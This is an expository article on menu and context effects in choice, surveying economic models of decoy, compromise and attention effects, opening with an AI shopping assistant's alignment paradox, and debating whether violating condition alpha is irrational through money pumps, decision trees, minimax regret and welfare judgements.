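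An AI shopping system could also choose which options a person sees, and the context effect would then influence the person's choice rather than the AI's. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, without testing any AI model. In their analysis, an AI assistant shows the shopper the two products that are truly best for them, while an AI agent picks the best one itself. They assume that the agent is free of context effects but that the shopper gives too much weight to whichever of price and quality stands out.

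Suppose a shopper values a premium product at $100 and a basic one at $40. She buys the premium one for $50 when the basic one costs $25, a gain to her of $50. An assistant then replaces the basic product with a middling one that she values at $84 and can buy for $36, while the premium price falls to $48. The premium product is still the better deal, with a gain of $52 against $48. But because the two are now close in quality, the price difference weighs more in her choice. If she counts each dollar of price as $1.50, the premium product scores 28 and the middling one 30. She buys the middling one and gains $48, which is $2 less than before, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and her original choice had become cheaper. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. In their model, some shoppers can lose this way even when shoppers as a whole gain.

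## Models that let the menu change attention or weight

Many economists explain context effects by assuming that people choose the best option, but that the menu changes how much each attribute counts or which options they notice. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, for example, the shopper always buys the product with the higher score, but her scores depend on which two products she sees. A model that allows enough of these changes could fit any choices, so it explains something only if it rules some choices out.

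### Weights that depend on the range

Two models give each attribute a weight that depends only on its range, the gap between the highest and lowest score on the menu. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) assumes that a wider range makes any given difference in the attribute seem smaller. *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (Kőszegi and Szeidl, 2013) assumes that a wider range attracts attention and so gives the attribute more weight. Focusing may lead someone comparing California with the Midwest to think mainly about the weather, because the two places differ much less in other things that affect happiness.

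Flats X and Y score (8, 4) and (4, 8) on size and location, and the decoy D scores (7, 2). Adding D widens the range of location scores from 4 to 6 and leaves the range of size scores at 4. The simplest relative-thinking model divides each score by its attribute's range, and the simplest focusing model multiplies each score by that range.

| Rule | Menu | X | Y | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by range | X and Y | 3 | 3 | – |
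| | X, Y and D | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.08 |
| Multiply by range | X and Y | 48 | 48 | – |
| | X, Y and D | 56 | 64 | 40 |

Relative thinking therefore produces an attraction effect, and focusing produces the opposite. Kőszegi and Szeidl allow for people who dismiss a clearly inferior option before it affects their focus. If people dismiss D, they continue to value X and Y equally, so focusing still produces no attraction effect.

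Dividing by the range is an extreme case, in which only proportions matter. In the general version of relative thinking, the weight falls as the range grows, but more slowly than the range rises. One formula that Bushong and colleagues suggest is

weight = (1 − ρ) + ρ / (range + ξ),

where ρ sets the strength of the effect and ξ keeps the weight finite. If ρ is 0.5 and ξ is 1, the weight is 0.6 for a range of 4 and approaches 0.5 as the range grows. This limits what a decoy can do. Suppose a flat is four points larger than Y and five points worse in location. On the most favourable menu possible, its advantage counts for 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and its disadvantage for at least 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so no decoy can make this person prefer it to Y. If the location is only 4.5 points worse, a decoy can. Bushong and colleagues also prove that a seller can add options that stop any later decoy from steering buyers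 to something much worse.

Bushong and colleagues also use relative thinking to explain why people are more willing to drive for 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one. They assume that people consider the option of buying nothing, so that spending ranges from zero to either $15 or $125. They predict that adding a third option, a 50-minute drive that saves $11, would make the 20-minute drive more attractive, because the longer drive widens the range of travel times but not the range of spending.

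Neither model produces a compromise effect among equally good options, because adding Z = (12, 0) widens both ranges equally and leaves the three flats tied.

Phantom decoys create another difficulty. An unavailable flat at (9, 5) widens the range of size from 4 to 5 and leaves the range of location unchanged. If people count it when they judge the range, dividing by the range gives X 2.6 and Y 2.8. The phantom then hurts the flat it resembles, contrary to most experiments with consumer products. Bushong and colleagues suggest that people sometimes treat the missing option as information. For instance, an employer who learns that a candidate with excellent interview skills has taken another job may conclude that interview skills matter.

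### Salience

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, compare each option with the menu's average instead of using the range. An attribute is salient for an option, and gets extra weight, when it stands out from that average more than the option's other attributes do. The same attribute can therefore get extra weight for one option but not another.

Adding D lowers the average location score from 6 to 4.67. X's score of 4 is now close to the average, so its main weakness no longer stands out. But Y's score of 8 stands out more, which helps Y. Whether X or Y gains depends on how the model measures distance from the average, so the verbal description of salience alone does not predict an attraction effect here.

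Guo and colleagues mention that when the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing one rose. Salience theory explains this by the higher average price, which made the old bread maker's price stand out less. Relative thinking explains the rise equally well, because the new bread maker also widened the range of prices. To distinguish the two theories, an experimenter has to widen the range while keeping the average the same. Salience theory predicts that this will have no effect.

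### Evidence on the effect of range

Laboratory purchasing experiments have supported relative thinking. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Participants bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices. He estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by about 17%.

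Evidence from payments spread over time favours focusing. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016) report an experiment in which people chose between streams of payments, with each payment date treated as an attribute. People were more likely to choose a stream when the menu also included options that nobody chose but that widened the range of payments on the date when that stream paid best.

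Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, tested range and dominance separately. He gave 207 people choices between gambles, which they played for real money with dice. In terms of the flats, his decoys for X resembled these:

- a standard decoy at (7, 3), which is worse than X but not worse than Y in every respect
- a distant decoy at (5, 0), which doubles the range of location and still beats Y on size
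- a decoy at (4, 0), which doubles the range in the same way but is no better than Y on either attribute

Relative thinking predicts that the second and third decoys help X equally, and more than the first. Castillo compared groups who saw a decoy for one gamble with groups who saw the matching decoy for the other. The target gained 6.8 percentage points with the standard decoys and 4.6 with the distant ones, and lost 3.8 with the decoys that both gambles dominated. Widening the range therefore did not strengthen the effect, and without asymmetric dominance it seemed to hurt the target, as focusing predicts. That loss was significant only at the 10% level. Comparing each person's own choices gave a larger loss, of 9.1 points, but only when people saw the decoys in one order. Castillo also found that people moved towards safer gambles as the session went on, which probably explains part of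 the larger loss.

These conflicting results might depend on how complicated the choice is. Bushong and colleagues suggested that people think in relative terms when there are few attributes, but focus on the widest ranges when there are many. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested this by asking 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two were the same for everyone. One paid £2.20 for counting symbols in nine images, and the other paid £2.70 for 12 images. The other two, one obviously best and one obviously worst, widened the range of either pay or effort without changing the averages. In the complex version, every contract also included some translating and some waiting. Another group of about 800 ranked the simple contracts and received a small bonus if they finished within 30 seconds.

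| Contracts | Preferred the £2.20 contract, wide range of effort | Preferred it, wide range of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Two attributes, time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% |

Focusing predicts a higher figure in the first column, because people who pay more attention to effort should prefer the job with less of it. The difference was large with four attributes and under time pressure, but the simple contracts showed no range effect. Bushong and colleagues had found a relative-thinking effect of about ten points with similar contracts, so the new experiment supports only half of their conjecture. If haste encourages focusing, that might also help explain why the attraction effect weakens under time pressure. A model that combines focusing and relative thinking would have to specify in advance which choices count as complex. Otherwise,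 it could fit a result in either direction.

In both models, an option that lies within the existing ranges also has no effect on the relative shares of the others. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added a second decoy inside those ranges, which should have left the target's relative share unchanged. On average, that share fell significantly, so people respond to more than the highest and lowest scores.

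Peter Landry and Ryan Webb's model in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) does respond to every option. It compares an option's score a with each rival's score b by calculating a / (a + b). In a simple version that adds up these fractions, X and Y each get 1 when they are the only two options. Adding D gives X 2.20 and Y 2.16, which puts X slightly ahead. Adding Z = (12, 0) instead gives X 2.40 and Y 2.25, which is a compromise effect. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* reports that the divisive normalisation described earlier fitted data from two experiments better than a range model did.

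### Choosing from a shortlist

The menu can also affect which options a person rules out before comparing the others. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti modeled people who use one criterion to eliminate some options and then a second to choose the best of the rest.

Suppose a woman choosing a flat first drops any whose location is at least three points worse than another's, then takes the largest one left. The flats, scored for size and location, are P = (8, 4), Q = (6, 6) and R = (5, 8). From P and Q she takes P, because the locations are only two points apart and P is larger. When R is also available, she drops P, whose location is four points worse than R's, and takes Q because it is larger than R. Adding R switches her choice from P to Q, although both criteria stay the same.

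Manzini and Mariotti replace condition alpha with two weaker conditions, and prove that a person's choices fit some pair of criteria exactly when both conditions hold. The first condition, which also holds in the model of reactance described earlier, is that someone who takes x from each of two menus also takes it from the combined menu. The diner violates this condition if he prefers chicken to frog legs. In that case neither other dish can eliminate chicken, and chicken beats each of them on one of the two criteria, so the model implies that he would still take chicken when all three are available.

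The same argument shows that shortlisting is a poor explanation of the attraction effect. If someone chooses Y over X, but chooses X once D is added, the model requires her to choose D over Y when only those two are available. This is implausible, because D is a worse flat than X, and she already chooses Y over X. An experimenter could test the prediction by offering Y and D alone.

The second condition is that someone who chooses x over y in a pair, and also chooses x from a larger menu that includes y, never chooses y from a menu that adds only some of the larger menu's other options to the pair. A diner who chooses chicken over steak, switches to steak when frog legs are added, and returns to chicken when snails are added too cannot be using a shortlist of this kind.

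### Options that go unnoticed

In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay assume that a person has one ranking but may overlook some options. Their only restriction on attention is that removing an overlooked option does not change which options she notices.

With this restriction, we can infer part of her ranking from her choices. If she takes x from a menu but takes something else when y is removed, she must have noticed y. Since she took x when both were available, she ranks x above y. Rankings inferred this way must never form a cycle, and this condition replaces alpha.

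The diner's choices satisfy this condition. He chooses steak from the three-dish menu but switches to chicken when the frog legs are removed, so he must have noticed the frog legs and preferred steak to them. His choices don't show whether he prefers steak to chicken. He may prefer chicken but have overlooked it on the longer menu, or prefer steak but have overlooked it on the shorter one.

This model fits all 24 of the possible choice functions on three options described earlier. Every inference comes from the three-option menu and ranks the option chosen there above another, so the inferences cannot form a cycle. The usual experiment with a target, a competitor and a decoy therefore cannot refute the model, at least if each person always makes the same choice from the same menu.

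With four options, the model does rule out some behaviour. For example, a tiny, perfectly located flat, W = (0, 12), could join X, Y and Z. A person might take the middle flat whenever there are three, but the more extreme one from {X, Z} and from {Y, W}. She takes X from {X, Y, Z} and switches to Z when Y is removed, so X must rank above Y. She also takes Y from {X, Y, W} and switches to W when X is removed, so Y must rank above X. No single ranking allows both, whatever she overlooks.

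### Attention and probabilities

A person may also give an option less attention without ignoring it completely. *The Focal Luce Model* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2016) treats some options on each menu as focal and multiplies their Luce weights by the same factor. If only the middle Minolta camera is focal, multiplying its weight by about 2.6 reproduces the shares of all three cameras.

It is easy to fit the model to one menu in this way, but the model also predicts choices between pairs. In its simpler version, both options in a pair are equally focal. On any menu of three, at least two options must be both focal or both non-focal, so the odds between those two must be the same as when they are offered alone. The cheapest and most expensive cameras should therefore split the choices about equally when only those two are offered. This version would be refuted if adding a third option to each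 pair changed the odds for all three pairs.

Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014), in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*, assume instead that people look at options in a fixed order of priority. The probability that the chooser takes the first option is its Luce probability, which is its weight divided by the total weight of the options. If she does not take it, she moves on to the next, and if she reaches the end without taking any, she leaves with nothing.

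Their example comes from an experiment John Doyle and colleagues ran in a British grocery shop. Customers chose a cheap own-brand tin of Spar baked beans over Heinz 19% of the time, and 33% of the time when a more expensive Spar tin was also available. Suppose shoppers look at Heinz first, then the cheap Spar tin, then the expensive one, and that the weights are 4, 1 and 1. Without the expensive tin, they take Heinz 80% of the time and the cheap tin 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With it, Heinz falls to 67% and the cheap tin rises to 5.6% (1/3 × 1/6). Fewer shoppers take Heinz when the expensive tin is available, so more go on to consider the cheap one. The rise violates regularity, but it is much smaller than the one in the shop, and the share who buy nothing also rises, from 16% to 23%.

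The option that a person looks at first cannot gain in this way, because a larger menu only lowers its Luce probability. The model therefore rules out a person who chooses each of two options more often, as a share of all choices, when that option's own decoy is added. Simonson's two beers may show this pattern, but the students may have looked at them in different orders, so a proper test would need repeated choices by the same people.

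### Two models from 2026

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* also includes a second rule, separate from the one described earlier, that can produce an attraction effect. Each attribute has some probability of getting the person's attention, and the rule divides that probability among the options according to their rank on the attribute. With three options, the best gets 1/2 of the probability, the second 1/3 and the last 1/6. An option's chance of being chosen is the average of its shares across the attributes. With the remaining probability, the person chooses nothing.

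Suppose size gets attention with probability 0.6 and location with probability 0.7. With only X and Y available, Y is chosen more often because it is better on location, which gets more attention. When D = (7, 2) is added, X ranks first on size and second on location, while Y ranks last on size and first on location. X is then chosen 27% of the time and Y 22.5%, which reverses their order. But D is chosen 16% of the time, far more than the 2% or so that is usual for dominated decoys.

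The paper also proves that this rule cannot produce a compromise effect. Among X, Y and Z, the middle flat is second on both attributes, so it gets 1/3 of the attention to each. Each extreme flat gets 1/2 on one attribute and 1/6 on the other. The middle flat's share is therefore always the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both. This holds for every individual, whatever their attention, so it also holds for a group. The middle Minolta's lead over both other cameras contradicts the rule if price and quality are the only attributes.

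Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, cover options that people can see but not choose. In their model, a person notices each visible option with a fixed probability. Some options then bring others to mind, and she chooses the best available option she has thought of. Their example is the Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car that looks like a Porsche Taycan. Even before the Xiaomi was on sale, publicity for it could lead some buyers to consider the Porsche.

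Suppose a person prefers X to Y, notices each flat with probability 1/2, and thinks of X whenever she notices D. Without D, she takes X 50% of the time, Y 25% and nothing 25%. With D, she takes X 75% of the time and Y 12.5%. The result is the same if someone else has already taken D, because she only has to see it. If D brings Y to mind instead, and she prefers Y to X, the model produces a repulsion effect. In Natenzon's model, unavailable options can also matter, but through what they reveal about the others.

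Li and colleagues' model can explain many patterns because researchers infer the links from choices. But in the model, showing a person another option can only add to what she thinks of, so it can never make her more likely to choose nothing. Choice overload, in which people buy less from a longer menu, would count against the model.

### Estimating menu effects from data

Other researchers make almost no assumptions about why the menu matters and estimate its effects directly. The universal logit, which McFadden and others introduced in 1977, gives each option a separate utility on every menu. It can reproduce any positive choice probabilities, because the researcher can set each utility to the logarithm of the option's probability on that menu.

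A random utility model becomes equally permissive if it allows negative numbers of people. Yang and Brandenburger use a result by Dogan and Yildiz to show that such a model fits any choice probabilities over a finite set of options. In the earlier example, adding Z changed an even split between X and Y to 60 for X, 38 for Y and 2 for Z. The model fits these choices if, out of 100 people, −10 rank Z first and X second, 12 rank Z first and Y second, 60 rank X first and 38 rank Y first.

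*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to make the universal logit more manageable. It divides an option's utility into a part that does not depend on the menu, a part for the effect of each other option, a part for the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. A dominated decoy has a positive effect on its target, and a near-copy has a negative effect on the option it resembles. In this model, the compromise effect is the joint effect of two extremes on the middle option. Each layer of the network adds one more level of interaction, so a researcher can limit the complexity of the effects by choosing the number of layers. The network predicted choices at least as well as the leading alternatives.

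If the full network has no information about the options' attributes, it can approximate any pattern of choice, so no observed shares could refute it. Limiting it to the effects of single options makes it testable, but only with at least four options, because with three these effects can reproduce any shares, including a compromise effect. With four options, a researcher can estimate the effects from the pairs and triples, predict the shares on the full menu, and compare the prediction with people's actual choices.

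## Whether choosing this way is irrational

A model can fit a person's choices without showing whether the choices make sense. In the standard theory, as Rubinstein describes it, a rational person decides what is desirable before asking what is feasible, so what the person wants cannot depend on the menu. But this definition doesn't explain why the diner or the polite guest should want to be rational in this sense. Defenders of condition alpha argue mainly that people who violate it will waste money and that they will contradict themselves when a decision comes in stages.

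### Paying for every swap

Suppose a woman takes X from {X, Y} and Y from {X, Y, Z}, and cares enough about each choice to pay $1 for it. A trader can exploit her as follows:

1. She holds Y while X and Z are also available.
2. The trader withdraws Z. She now prefers X, and pays $1 to swap.
3. The trader brings Z back. She prefers Y again, and pays another $1.

She now has the option she started with but $2 less, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, bases such arguments on the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He doesn't think it matters that few people will meet such a trader, because whether someone is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to face.

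The money pump does not work on the diner. In the earlier example, seeing frog legs on the menu made steak worth 3 more to him than chicken. If he has ordered chicken when the waiter mentions frog legs, he can pay 1 to switch to steak and still expect to be 2 better off. When the frog legs run out, he still thinks the chef is probably good, so he keeps the steak and pays nothing more. If he found out that the waiter was adding and removing frog legs to collect fees, he would no longer treat them as evidence about the chef, and he would not pay at all.

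The online post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* gives an example in which the third option reveals a fact of arithmetic. Someone must choose between a bet that pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2 and a bet that pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the £30 bet seems to have at most a one in four chance of winning, and she takes the £10 bet. Then she is offered a third bet, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. She can check that this is true, and since the smallest factor is 71, the £30 bet is certain to win. She switches to the £30 bet and, as a reply to the post points out, would keep it even if the third bet were withdrawn.

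Someone who learns nothing from Z can still avoid the pump by thinking ahead. If she knows that Z will return, she knows she will then want Y. Swapping Y for X and back again would cost her $2 and leave her with the Y she already has, so she declines. If the trader withdraws Z for good, she pays $1 once and gets X, which she prefers to Y when Z is unavailable.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but he describes another that exploits people who think ahead. It works on someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A and can pay a small fee to keep it permanently. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, she can swap A for C. She knows she would accept C at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between keeping A for a fee and ending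 up with B, so she pays the fee. She could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

The diner's choices between pairs do not form a cycle, so this money pump does not work on him. In *Rationality in Economics*, the economist Peter Hammond objects more generally that money pumps concern preferences between two options, and do not explain why those preferences should determine what someone chooses from a larger menu.

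A similar trap can work even without a circle. Suppose the woman holds X, and the trader offers to let her keep it permanently for $1. If she refuses, he will show her Y and Z and let her swap for free. She foresees that she would then choose Y from the three. If she compares Y with X minus $1 as though nothing else were available, she prefers X and pays, although she could have kept it for nothing.

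The philosophical essay *Rational choice* argues that she should ask which outcomes are worth choosing from everything still possible, rather than make that kind of comparison. When the trader makes his first offer, Z is still possible, so she wants Y, refuses to pay and gets Y for free. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden also found in *On money pumps* (2001) that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be safe from money pumps.

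### When a decision comes in stages

Hammond does not think that money pumps justify the standard theory, and offers a different argument. It uses decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices a person may face one after another. He makes three assumptions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the person has some way of behaving in every finite tree that leads to results of the kind in question.
- **Dynamic consistency:** once the person has made some of the choices, the rest of the tree counts as a tree in its own right, and the person behaves in it as they would if they had started there.
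- **Consequentialism:** the results a person ends up with depend only on which results the tree makes available, and not on its shape.

Hammond proves that anyone who satisfies all three must choose according to a ranking. The polite guest shows why. Suppose his host first offers him the large slice of cake, and says that if he declines he can have the small or the medium one. He takes the medium slice when all three are on a plate, and all three are available here, so consequentialism requires him to end up with the medium one again. He must therefore decline the large slice and then choose medium over small. Dynamic consistency then requires him to choose medium over small when they are the only slices on the plate, but in that case he takes the small one. Any violation of condition alpha produces the same conflict in a decision tree of this shape.

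A defender of the guest can reject dynamic consistency. The guest has just turned down the large slice, so he can take the medium one without looking greedy, which he could not do if the plate had held only two slices. Hammond considers dynamic consistency almost a tautology, because one can define behaviour at each step as behaviour in the rest of the tree. With that definition, the guest violates consequentialism instead, since he faces the same two slices in both cases and takes different ones. His defence is the same under either definition: the slices still available are not all that matters.

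Hammond points out a difficulty for people who take past options into account. They may also have passed over something before the tree began, and then the tree does not describe their whole problem. The guest has an answer, because good manners concern only the slices his host has offered. But suppose a flat-hunter takes X if an agent first shows her an inferior flat, D, and Y otherwise. She would find it hard to explain why a flat she never wanted should affect her choice between the other two, so Hammond's argument is stronger against her than against the guest. It does not count against the diner, because he learned something from the frog legs, and Hammond's trees include learning as a step.

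The guest could instead keep dynamic consistency and count looking greedy as part of the result. Hammond allows this. According to a summary of his 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and the decision process itself, must count as a consequence. But unrestricted domain would then require the guest to have a way of choosing between a medium slice with a larger one beside it and a medium slice that is the largest on the plate, even though no plate can offer both.

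Gustafsson discusses the same problem in the case of Maurice, who thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could go to Rome. Gustafsson solves it by describing the result in terms of what Maurice may reasonably care about, which is cowardice, not the list of alternatives. Maurice could face a choice between mountaineering and a stay at home that isn't cowardly, so a money pump could test his preference between the two.

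*Rational choice* proposes a weaker requirement than consequentialism. A person must end up with something they would have accepted from the full set of results, however their choices are divided into stages. Some violations of condition alpha pass this test. For example, a diner might be happy with either steak or chicken from the three-dish menu, but insist on chicken from the two-dish menu. Any sequence of choices among the three dishes can leave him with a dish he would have accepted at the start.

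The original diner fails the test if his choice at each stage depends only on the dishes that remain. Suppose he first accepts or refuses frog legs, and then chooses between steak and chicken as though frog legs had never been offered. He ends up with frog legs or chicken, but he would have chosen steak from all three. In general, someone who chooses this way can violate condition alpha and still pass the test only if they would accept more than one option from the larger menu. The diner passes because he remembers the frog legs when he chooses between steak and chicken.

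The essay applies its test to a puzzle about a self-torturer. Each week for 100 weeks, he can accept $10,000 in return for a permanent increase in pain that is too small to notice. He prefers each step to the one before, but if he could choose from the full range, he would not choose the last step, which is a million dollars and constant agony. These preferences are irrational on the standard view, but according to *Rational choice*, they can be rational as long as he refuses the money at some point.

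### A decision rule that breaks condition alpha

Some violations come from minimax regret, a rule that statisticians and economists recommend. Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop without knowing how likely a wet or dry year is. She works out how far each crop would fall short of the best available crop in a wet year and in a dry year. She then plants the crop whose largest shortfall is smallest.

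| Crop | Profit in a wet year | Profit in a dry year | Largest shortfall, A and B only | Largest shortfall, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 10 |

She plants A when only A and B are available, but B when C is available too. Adding C raises the best possible profit in a dry year from 5 to 9, so A falls further short of the best. B's largest shortfall is still 6, in a wet year.

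*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns against confusing minimax regret with maximin, which picks the option with the best worst result. A and C can both earn nothing, so a farmer who used maximin would plant B on either menu. Maximin satisfies condition alpha because a crop's worst profit does not depend on which other crops are available.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because he thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Condition alpha is sometimes called the Chernoff axiom for this reason, as *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) notes. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski replies that Chernoff stated this view without arguing for it, and he does not consider the rule's violation of condition alpha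 a good reason to give it up. When minimax regret picks a single option, no other option dominates it.

Manski uses "regret" only as a name for the shortfall, whether or not anyone feels it. Another defence is that regret is a real harm. If the farmer would spend a dry year thinking about the 9 she could have earned from C, then planting A is worse for her when C is available than when it is not. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies people who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Their choices can look inconsistent, and even circular, to an observer who records only what did happen. But this defence does not fully justify minimax regret, because someone who counts regret as a harm would weigh it against profit, whereas the rule ranks options only by their largest shortfall.

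The rule also leaves people open to manipulation. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in some scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make the first one the minimax regret choice. The extra option must do so well in that scenario that the first option's rivals fall far short, and badly enough elsewhere that nobody picks it. A company that sells seed for crop B could therefore benefit from telling farmers about C. The proof does not work for a version of the rule that uses median regret, which extreme results affect less.

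Chernoff's word "undesirable" does not quite fit C, which is the best crop in a dry year. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker condition for minimax regret, which is that new options must not change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, at least one old option is still among the best. A dominated decoy is never better than its target, so it cannot raise the best available result. A farmer who minimised regret would therefore ignore the decoy, so regret cannot justify the attraction effect.

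A rule that compares options with the worst available result would respond to decoys. Suppose crop X earns 8 in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, while crop Y earns 4 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one. Each is the worst option in one kind of year. If a decoy that earns 7 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one is added, X beats the worst result by at least 1 in both kinds of year, while Y is still the worst option in a wet year. Someone who wanted the largest guaranteed margin above the worst result would then choose X. But the decoy doesn't change what X or Y earns, so this person would need a reason to care about the margin.

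### Which choice shows what is good for someone

Economists often judge what is good for people by what they choose. This assumes a lot even when the choices are consistent. Rubinstein points out that a rational person can have preferences that everyone else thinks are against his interests, and Hammond notes that even a very unreasonable ranking satisfies his assumptions. When someone chooses X over Y on one menu and Y over X on another, an economist also has to decide which choice shows what is good for that person.

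In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting only choices that a person never reverses when judging what is better for them. Under their rule, x is better for someone than y if they never choose y when x is available. These judgements cannot form a circle, because if x were better than y, y than z, and z than x, the person could not choose anything from {x, y, z}. An economist can also apply the rule without knowing why people choose as they do.

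| Person | What the rule implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Diner | Steak and chicken are both better than frog legs | Steak or chicken |
| Polite guest | The small and medium slices are both better than the large one | Small or medium |
| Buyer moved by a decoy | Both main flats are better than the decoy | X or Y |

An obvious objection is that the rule may rank few options. In all three cases, it cannot rank the two options whose order reversed. More evidence can only make this worse, because a single contrary choice from any menu cancels a judgement. That choice may be due to chance, since people do not always choose the same thing from the same menu. In the 1982 decoy experiment, some students chose the target without the decoy and the competitor with it, perhaps at random, and the rule could not rank the two options for them either.

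The judgements the rule does make can also mislead. The guest never takes the large slice because he would look greedy, so the rule ranks it last, even though he would enjoy it most. If the host served it to him, he would not look greedy, and it might well be the best slice for him.

Bernheim and Rangel also suggested setting aside choices made under a known distortion. One of their examples is an American in London who looks left before crossing and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His step doesn't show that he wanted to be hit, because we know he was looking the wrong way. Economists need this kind of independent evidence of a mistake before they set a choice aside, because otherwise they could discard any choice they disapproved of.

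The diner makes no such mistake. If both menus come from the same kitchen, he knew more about it when he saw the longer one, so his choice of steak is the better guide to which dish is better for him. If they come from different restaurants, each choice may be right for the restaurant where he made it. The guest makes no mistake either, but an economist can't say which slice is better for him without knowing what else was on the plate.

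A decoy can help people who are unsure what the main options are worth, as in the model of Howes and colleagues, and decoys sometimes made the macaques more accurate. The reversal alone therefore does not show that the decoy misled the buyer. Her choice of Y from the pair does not necessarily show what she really wants either, since the pair also sets a range against which she judges size and location. A seller's wish to push X is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that X is worse for her.

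Better evidence would come from the buyer. If she had said beforehand that location mattered most, and then chose the badly located flat only when the decoy was present, an economist would have some reason to discount that choice. He could also explain the decoy's effect to her and let her choose again. *Rational choice* quotes a similar test, in which behaviour is irrational if explaining the theory to the person could change it. After hearing the explanation, the diner would still order steak, and the guest would still leave the largest slice. The buyer might change her mind, or she might decide that she likes X.
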